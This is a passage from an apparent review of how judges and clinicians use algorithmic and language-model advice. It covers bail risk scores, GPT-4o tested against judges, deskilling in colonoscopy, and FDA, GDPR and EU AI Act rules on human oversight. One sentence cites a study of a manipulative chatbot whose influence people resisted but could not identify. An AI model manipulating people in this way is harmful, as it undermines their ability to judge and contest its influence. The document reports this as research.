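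The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Many judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, presumably because it copied their general policy without their day-to-day inconsistency.

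Kleinberg and colleagues also could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. To address this, they used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues later did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known.

Greater consistency between judges is another reason for them to defer to algorithmic advice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,361 bail cases heard by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, where a defendant's freedom depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. Individual magistrates ruled the same way in similar cases about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

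The same study also contains evidence for the other side. The researchers fitted simple decision trees to each magistrate's record and looked for rulings that no good tree could explain. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and found that every one was explained by an error in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Software deciding alone would have missed all of these.

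Kleinberg's figures are for a court that always follows the model. No court does this, and the Wisconsin and Kentucky results suggest that judges would reject much of the model's advice. Kleinberg also estimated the gains for a machine-learning model, not a points score like the PSA, although Angelova and colleagues found that the simple score in their city predicted misconduct almost as well as a model of Kleinberg's type. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where these mistakes occurred would have clearly improved outcomes. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

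Another objection is that the judges and the model may have had different goals. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but some evidently also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that this can be seen as disobedience or as the usual way judges adapt statutes to avoid unpopular results. If the judges were disobeying the law, the model corrected their decisions, but if they were adapting it, the model was better at a task they saw as only part of their job.

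### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran tested the same disagreement on legal questions, where there is no later outcome to predict. They reused an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn had given 31 US federal judges a fictionalized version of a real war crimes appeal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. An earlier ruling supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Of these two factors, only the ruling was legally relevant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when they began, 25 times on each of the four combinations of defendant and ruling.

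GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character, while the judges responded to the defendant's character and showed no significant response to the precedent. They differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. In the other three versions, their rates of upholding the conviction were within 16 percentage points of each other.

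The judges' written reasons cited legal materials, as judges are expected to, and never mentioned sympathy, so a reader could not have learned from them what had influenced the judges' decisions. In three cases, the reasons even favored the opposite result. These findings support the reply by Baum and colleagues that people's accounts of their own reasons are only approximate. They also weaken any argument for human judges that rests on the quality of their explanations.

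The experiment was small. It used a single case, with about eight judges for each version, and gave them an hour to decide. A judge might also reasonably have treated remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war. The 100 model runs all used the same model, so they measure its consistency and don't show how 100 different judges would behave.

When Posner and Saran reran the test with other models and settings, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, most results resembled the original. But half of the runs in which a model could read the complete case file showed some effect of sympathy, though in one run the effect went in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it worked from summaries. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o received the uncut briefs and agreed facts, which contained the details about the defendant's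 character.

A model that follows the law more closely is not necessarily the better judge. Law students who took the same test behaved much like GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran argue that few people would prefer students to experienced judges. But students might be better at applying a precedent and worse at everything else a judge does, which weakens the argument. Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard can show whose decisions were better. They would let AI decide only disputes that require applying rules mechanically, with a human judge able to review the result.

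A language model that respects precedent may still judge risk poorly. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, the facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the human judge, and it would have done so in every group of defendants they examined.

In the largest trial of a language model in court, the software was not asked to decide cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved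 about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which is some reassurance about quality, though people may accept a poor judgment because they cannot afford to appeal.

The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to look up legal concepts and improve their drafts. Those who had the specific training used it four times as much as those who took the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to check, and gave it more text to edit or summarise.

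## Observation and interviews in hospitals and courts

Court records show how often judges depart from a score, but not whether those judges weighed the score, misread it or never looked at it. To find out, researchers have interviewed judges and clinicians and watched them at work. Interviews reveal people's reasons, as far as they know them and are willing to give them. Observation shows what people do, at least while someone is watching, but usually at only one or two sites. Neither method can establish how common a habit is or whether a tool improves decisions, but both can pick up things that a one-hour experiment leaves out, such as a judge who doesn't know the tool exists.

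### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's criminal courts introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the state legislature ordered its development. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions and sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk. Judges never see the score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which suggests that the judge should order a pre-sentence report. Otherwise it shows "NA". The reports were supposed to help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

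For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

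Judges may not like to admit that software influences them, so their word alone would be weak evidence. Nine said that judges don't want anybody telling them what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to themselves. However, the commission's figures support their account, since judges' decisions to order reports matched the tool's advice no more often after its introduction than before. The sample probably also overstates use of the tool, because only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and some of the others declined because they knew nothing about the tool.

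Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for ignoring the instrument. Even the four judges who actively promoted other risk assessment tools saw little value in this one. Pruss puts more weight on how the courts and the commission work. Judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and in the two most populous counties the reports mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of risk scores. The remaining label does not even distinguish low risk from high. The commission's training campaign then coincided with the start of the pandemic. Following the advice could also keep a low-risk defendant in jail while the court waited for a report, which can take 60 days or more.

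A database of sentences would not show whether a judge ignored the label or considered it and disagreed. High override rates are therefore poor evidence that judges are weighing a tool's advice. The Pennsylvania judges kept their effective authority over sentencing, which the tool had never put at risk.

### Scores in five-minute hearings

A pretrial score is harder to overlook, because a court officer presents it at the hearing. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in the United States and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. Staff most often said a hearing lasted five minutes. One judge said the reports on a defendant arrived as the clerk was calling the case.

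Judges used the scores differently depending on how much time they had. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said that a high score made him look for the reasons behind it to see whether he agreed, which is how an explanation is supposed to work. But he found scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. He used the score in place of the file on busy days and checked it against the file only when he had time. An experiment that gives every judge an hour per case would show only the checking.

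Judges also chose which scores to take seriously. Judge Garcia described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also complained that the scores did not account for weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases within half an hour, following a standard script. In the seventh case, the defence lawyer cited a low score to argue for release, but Garcia interrupted and ordered detention because the charge involved a high-capacity gun magazine. Her decision was consistent with what she had said in the interview, though this is one judge and one case.

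Judges' statements in court are less informative about their reasons. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges would say they were deciding "despite" the score and add a brief moral assessment of the case. Judge Hall admitted citing scores to justify decisions that a victim opposed. Defendants who hear that a score guided the decision therefore can't tell whether it made any difference.

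Hall's admission supports Albright's theory that a recommendation protects judges from blame, a theory the Kentucky bail data could not confirm. Esthappan argues that judges mainly use scores to legitimise punishment, but in Hall's example, a judge resists a victim's demand to lock someone up.

Surveys of judges have a similar weakness. In a 2019 survey cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. The tool could still have had almost no influence on their decisions, since the judge in the Wisconsin trial mostly agreed with the PSA even without seeing it.

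### Negotiating over treatment

Treatment decisions don't always fit the categories of accepting and overriding advice, because clinicians also choose a dose and a time. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud over Zoom while they chose treatments for four past sepsis patients. The advice came from a model that sorts patients into 750 states and estimates which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs would best prevent death for each state. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

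Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and the other three with it. From the transcripts, the researchers identified four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They adopted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed it completely or decided alone |
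| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

One negotiator was advised to start a blood-pressure drug but preferred to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A study that recorded only the first decision would count this as an override, although the patient might receive the drug that afternoon. Another clinician was happy to let the model set the amount of fluid once they agreed the patient needed some. That clinician had effective authority over the choice of treatment, but the model had a good deal of authority over the dose.

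Clinicians rated the model 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it listed the factors behind its assessment of the patient than when it gave only a recommendation. But their decisions matched its advice about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. Each percentage is based on only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The clinicians also all saw the versions in the same order, so practice could account for some of the difference in ratings.

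The advice may have unsettled clinicians more than it persuaded them. The share of decisions that matched the usual choice of the study's senior doctors was 63% without the advice and 50% with it. Yet only six of the 36 decisions that departed from the usual choice fully matched the model's. These differences could be due to chance, but counting only how often people follow advice would miss this kind of influence.

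Eleven of the clinicians said they would want to examine the patient next, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. On a ward, such examinations could have settled some of their disagreements with the model. The clinicians had only records to work from, so the study shows how they reasoned about advice but not what they would have done at the bedside.

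### Asking clinicians what they want, and watching them

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024), seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol discussed what they wanted from explanations. They preferred a tool that offered options over one that gave instructions, and they wanted short summaries they could click for more detail. They also pointed out that much of what they need to know comes from looking at the patient from the end of the bed. One doctor worried that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth. This may have happened to the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists.

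Another doctor expected the team to "respectfully ignore" any suggestion that did not fit the patient. This may be optimistic, given the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice. The Bristol study was two group interviews of about 35 minutes and included no consultants, the most senior doctors. It is useful evidence of what staff would welcome, but it can't show which explanations would help them.

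In a Norwegian project described in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. They also spent 73 hours observing clinicians. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. So the developers showed them predictions with no explanation and waited for questions.

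For the first infant, the tool and the clinicians agreed that the risk was low, and nobody asked for an explanation. For the second, the tool gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. A specialist, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen. The researchers then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying the same ten seconds of video until all three saw the sign that one of them had noticed. They hardly put it into words, which may be why they had been unable to describe the explanation they needed.

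The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video, so that clinicians could replay the parts the model rated as high risk. In the third infant's video, the graph rose near the end, where the clinicians found a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist on its own is usually a coincidence. The graph doesn't show how the model works, but it gave them something they knew how to check, much as Miller's evaluative AI is meant to do.

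The hardest case was the eighth infant. The clinicians had judged the risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the tool then put it at 76%. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said Hanne. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

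The hospital allowed the team to show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. This protected the infants and let the team see the tool's influence, because the clinicians had already made their own judgement. The study does not show how they would behave if they saw the prediction first. It covers nine infants, three clinicians and one serious disagreement. The clinicians came to trust the tool without knowing whether its predictions were right. They can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is between one and two.

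Experience affects how closely people check a tool. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that charts a patient's risk from visit to visit and shows which test results contribute most. Their 16 participants ranged from medical students to chief physicians. Each assessed ten past cases in a quiet office, five with the tool and five without. Activity logs showed that senior clinicians explored the data more. In interviews, they described challenging the model's logic, whereas junior clinicians used its output to organise their own analysis.

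Participants reported a lower workload and more confidence with the tool, but they were about as accurate as without it. Without better accuracy, the added confidence is a doubtful benefit, since a confident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague. The session, at just over an hour, was also too short to show whether the juniors were learning to analyse such cases or to depend on the tool.

### Who has to explain a disagreement

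Decision-makers have a formal right to override a tool, but using that right is riskier for them in some institutions than in others. In the pretrial courts, the lawyers and the public hear the score, so a judge who releases someone with a high score has particular reason to fear blame. Judges in one county called this fear a "rule" and named it after the local newspaper. In two of the four courts, the judges also had to stand for re-election. The Pennsylvania judges did not face this pressure, because hardly anyone seemed to notice whether they followed the label.

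The two court studies also suggest that busy judges respond to how advice affects their workload, regardless of how accurate the tool is. A pretrial score saves a judge from reading a file, while following the Pennsylvania label means ordering a report that delays the case by weeks. One of Pruss's interviewees predicted resistance to anything that slowed the courts down.

Pressure can also shift authority to people whom nobody regards as the decision-maker. Esthappan cites studies in which court officers adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own opinion. A judge who then follows the score is largely following the officer, but will be recorded as agreeing fully with the tool. Pruss found that probation officers have wide discretion over pre-sentence reports, which in one county recommend a specific sentence. Riley (2024) notes that little qualitative research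 has examined how staff administer pretrial risk assessments, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

Sánchez endorses a proposal that hospital clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. If only rejections need a written reason, accepting is quicker for a doctor with a full waiting room, whatever the doctor thinks of the advice. Requiring reasons for both removes that incentive but adds work to every case, and hurried doctors may paste in the same sentence each time.

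Sánchez also suggests monitoring how often clinicians and tools disagree, as a possible warning sign of unsafe use. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and the rate alone would not show whether anyone is checking the advice.

### When the skill to override fades

A doctor can catch a tool's mistake only if they can do some of its work themselves. Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether doctors lose this ability, because they search for polyps both with and without software that marks them on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

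Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors performed without the software after it had become part of their routine. They analysed 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

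The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling anyway. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, which can only account for differences the researchers recorded. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software.

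Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively. In an earlier study, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors used to waiting for a box to appear may keep that habit when the software is off. The result for the patient is the same, but a habit of attention may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether the effect lasts. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

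| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But hospitals that buy the software usually keep it, so their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system is down or they work somewhere that lacks it.

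The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained, on average, well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed. The trial also lacked a group that never used the software, and Wang and Baiocchi's method for isolating a skilling effect requires such a group.

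Two other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without the software did not decline over the three years after its introduction, though ordinary learning over that time could again have masked a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so individual talent could explain much of the difference. Overall, the evidence justifies concern about experienced doctors who switch between assisted and unassisted work, but doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

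If skill does fade, a hospital might not notice. Let *t* be the share of polyps that the software marks and *s* the share of the remaining polyps that the doctor finds. If the doctor checks every mark correctly, then

share of polyps found = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *s*

Suppose the software marks 90% of polyps and the doctor finds half of the rest, so together they find 95%. If the doctor's skills decline and the doctor finds only 30% of the rest, the total falls only slightly, to 93%. The loss of skill becomes serious when the software gets worse, perhaps because of a new camera. If the software marks only 60% of polyps, a doctor who finds half of the rest brings the total to 80%, while one who finds 30% brings it to 72%.

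Both doctors have the same formal authority to disregard the software, and neither is pressured to agree with it. The second has fewer occasions to use that authority, because a doctor has to see a polyp to overrule software that missed it. Combined figures for doctor and software would not show this difference as long as the software worked well. Sánchez therefore proposes also testing clinicians without their tools, although no one yet knows how often such tests would be needed or whether they would help preserve the skill.

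## What laws, regulators and courts require of the human who decides

Most laws on decision support tools require that a person be able to review a recommendation, override it or give other reasons for the decision. Several of them rely on explanations to make this possible. A doctor keeps the full legal right to disagree with software that marks polyps, even if she no longer searches for them carefully herself. The laws depend on assumptions about human behaviour that lawmakers seldom state.

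### Clinical software that doctors can check for themselves

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether a regulator examines a clinical tool at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which sets out how the agency interprets the Act, lists four criteria that exempt software must meet:

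1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
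4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion rules out most of the tools in the experiments with clinicians. Software that reads mammograms or classifies moles is a device even if it explains its recommendations, because it analyses images. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can qualify as non-device software. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

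For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The software should also show the patient facts that matter to the recommendation and point out any missing data. Doctors would therefore get the general information about the software that defenders of validation consider sufficient, and some of the case-by-case reasons that Baum and colleagues demand.

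In one FDA example, developers trained a tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The tool's label describes its purpose, users and outputs, but the tool fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot see which facts from the record it used, which of them influenced the recommendation most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. A tool for kidney failure can pass if it matches the patient's record to practice guidelines and shows which guideline criteria the patient meets.

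Congress has in effect let the doctor's review replace the regulator's. This relies heavily on the software's explanation, yet the criterion for exemption concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what doctors do with it. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing a biased model's bad reasons did not improve clinicians' decisions. The FDA adds only that developers may "in some cases" need to run usability tests. It required user testing for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a regulated device, but developers of exempt software have no such obligation.

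In the rule's favour, the exempt tools are probably easier to check than the ones in that experiment. A doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline line by line, and the experiments with mazes and logic questions suggest that explanations help most when checking is easy.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA made the substantive changes in its current guidance on 6 January 2026, without first asking for public comment, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). The version dated 29 January only corrected a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance is not binding. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, compares the current guidance with the 2022 version.

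| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Software had to offer more than one option | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Generally ruled out | Acceptable in some examples, such as the risk of future heart disease |
| Urgent decisions | Ruled out under the third criterion | Ruled out mainly under the fourth, because there is too little time to review the basis |
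| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth |

Software that gives one recommendation still fails the third criterion, so it remains a device by law. The FDA has only said that it does not plan to enforce device requirements for such software, and it could reverse that policy without new legislation. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Before any doctor has seen the patient, the developer will often have to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

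One example in the guidance is software that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The inventors of the reflection machine used almost the same decision to show why a surgeon should have to consider the alternative. Miller would presumably prefer the 2022 rule, which at least made developers show more than one option. But that rule was not clearly safer, since the radiologists who saw a ranked list followed GPT-4's wrong advice most often.

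The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision cannot review the basis of a recommendation. It therefore still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but may not regulate a longer-term prediction from the same data. It also still regulates sepsis alarms. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose predictions cover the next 24 hours, would presumably be a device under this guidance, even though it shows how much each input contributed.

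The observations in court support the FDA's reasoning, because a judge with no time to read the file used the score instead. However, the FDA looks at the urgency of the task the developer designed the software for. It expects users of non-urgent software to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence, but a family doctor with a full waiting room may not have the time.

The FDA describes two kinds of error from automation bias: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It asserts that the bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only source is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Better evidence of automation bias was available, such as the screening radiologists who made the second kind of error when they missed cancers that the AI had missed. But urgency is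 not the only cause, since incorrect advice also misled the physicians in Pakistan, who were not deciding urgently.

### When software alone has decided

European data protection law has special rules for decisions in which no human took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Other articles entitle people who face such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

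The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on how courts read that word. In the SCHUFA case, a German woman who had been refused a loan asked a credit agency how it had calculated her score. The agency withheld the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, neither company would have to explain anything useful, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

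The lender had formal authority, but the Court based its ruling on something close to effective authority. The facts were unusually clear, because the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

A 2025 ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, quote the Court as recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works, mainly so that people can contest the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a contrastive explanation, which tells people how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must weigh that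 claim against the person's right.

Neither case involved a doctor or a judge, so it is uncertain how far the SCHUFA test extends to them. A patient could argue that a hospital's doctors draw strongly on a score, but would struggle to prove it from the hospital's records. Showing that the doctors' decisions usually match the score would not be enough, since the Wisconsin judge's decisions mostly matched the PSA even when the judge had not seen it.

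### How a human in the process can weaken the right to an explanation

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a nodule in a patient's lung an 87% probability of being malignant. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The radiologist has a score and a heat map but cannot answer the question from either. Because the radiologist makes the diagnosis, the decision is probably not "solely" automated, so the patient probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, here weakens their legal claim to an explanation.

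Metikoš and van Domselaar see the same problem in court. The GDPR's right would help people facing a "robot judge", but courts mostly use software to assist human judges.

Article 86 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act closes part of this gap. It lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

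However, Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes tools that help judges research or apply the law, but most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations, but the wording of Article 86 does not support so broad a claim.

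| Decision | Right under the GDPR | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses a loan, drawing strongly on a score | Yes, since SCHUFA | Only for anything the GDPR does not cover |
| Radiologist diagnoses cancer with image software | Probably not | No |
| Nurse ranks emergency patients with a triage tool | Probably not | Yes |
| Judge rules with a tool that suggests how the law applies | Probably not | Yes |

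Emergency triage appears in the table because Annex III lists it separately. The annex also covers tools that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for health services. The European Commission's example is software that checks whether a person qualifies for a screening mammogram. Someone denied that mammogram could demand an explanation under Article 86, but someone whose doctor used AI to diagnose breast cancer could not. National laws on informed consent still require doctors to discuss treatment with their patients, but not necessarily to explain the software.

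The gap matters less if the doctor reached the diagnosis independently and can give the actual reasons. Buijsman's proposal to explain the decision rather than the tool would then be enough. The gap matters most when the doctor has deferred to the software and, as Ankolekar warns, may pass on the AI's conclusion as if it were an independent assessment. Patients cannot tell the difference unless someone also explains the software's role. Of the explanations Article 86 requires, this is the one that ordinary medical consent is least likely to provide.

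Even where the right applies, the Act leaves open what counts as a meaningful explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether the explanation should describe the system in general or the particular output. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predicts case outcomes but explains only in general terms how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether cases have legal merit, gives specific reasons for each result. These reasons look more useful to someone contesting the result, but a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. A litigant could therefore rebut them without addressing what actually caused the output.

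They also ask whether courts should accept less accurate software if it is easier to interpret. Their answer depends on the purpose of contesting a decision. If the only purpose is to correct errors, a court can weigh the benefits of an explanation against its drawbacks. If contesting a decision is also part of treating people with respect, litigants should get an explanation they can use even when it will not change the result.

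### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
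- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they concern what overseers are able to do, so a hospital could meet them all with a doctor who never disagreed with the software. Article 14 sets a specific procedure only for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities.

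Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, because the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Some of its causes are there too. A manufacturer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

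Awareness may also be the wrong thing to aim for. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, so people can apparently know about a bias without resisting it. Warnings about a manipulative chatbot made people comply less often but did not make them better at pointing out the manipulation, which suggests that people can also resist an influence without being able to identify it.

Enforcement will also be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a regulator trying to prove automation bias in a particular case would need to know what the unbiased decision should have been. Hospitals can sometimes find this out later, but nobody can for a defendant in jail. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly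 as well as require awareness of it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 14 will apply to the systems listed in Annex III, including court tools, from 2 December 2027, and to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that was the deadline for such systems to comply if they were already on the market when the duties began.

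Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, because it is in Chapter IX and the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. But the delayed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The same amendment relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to help staff learn about it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

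### State v. Loomis

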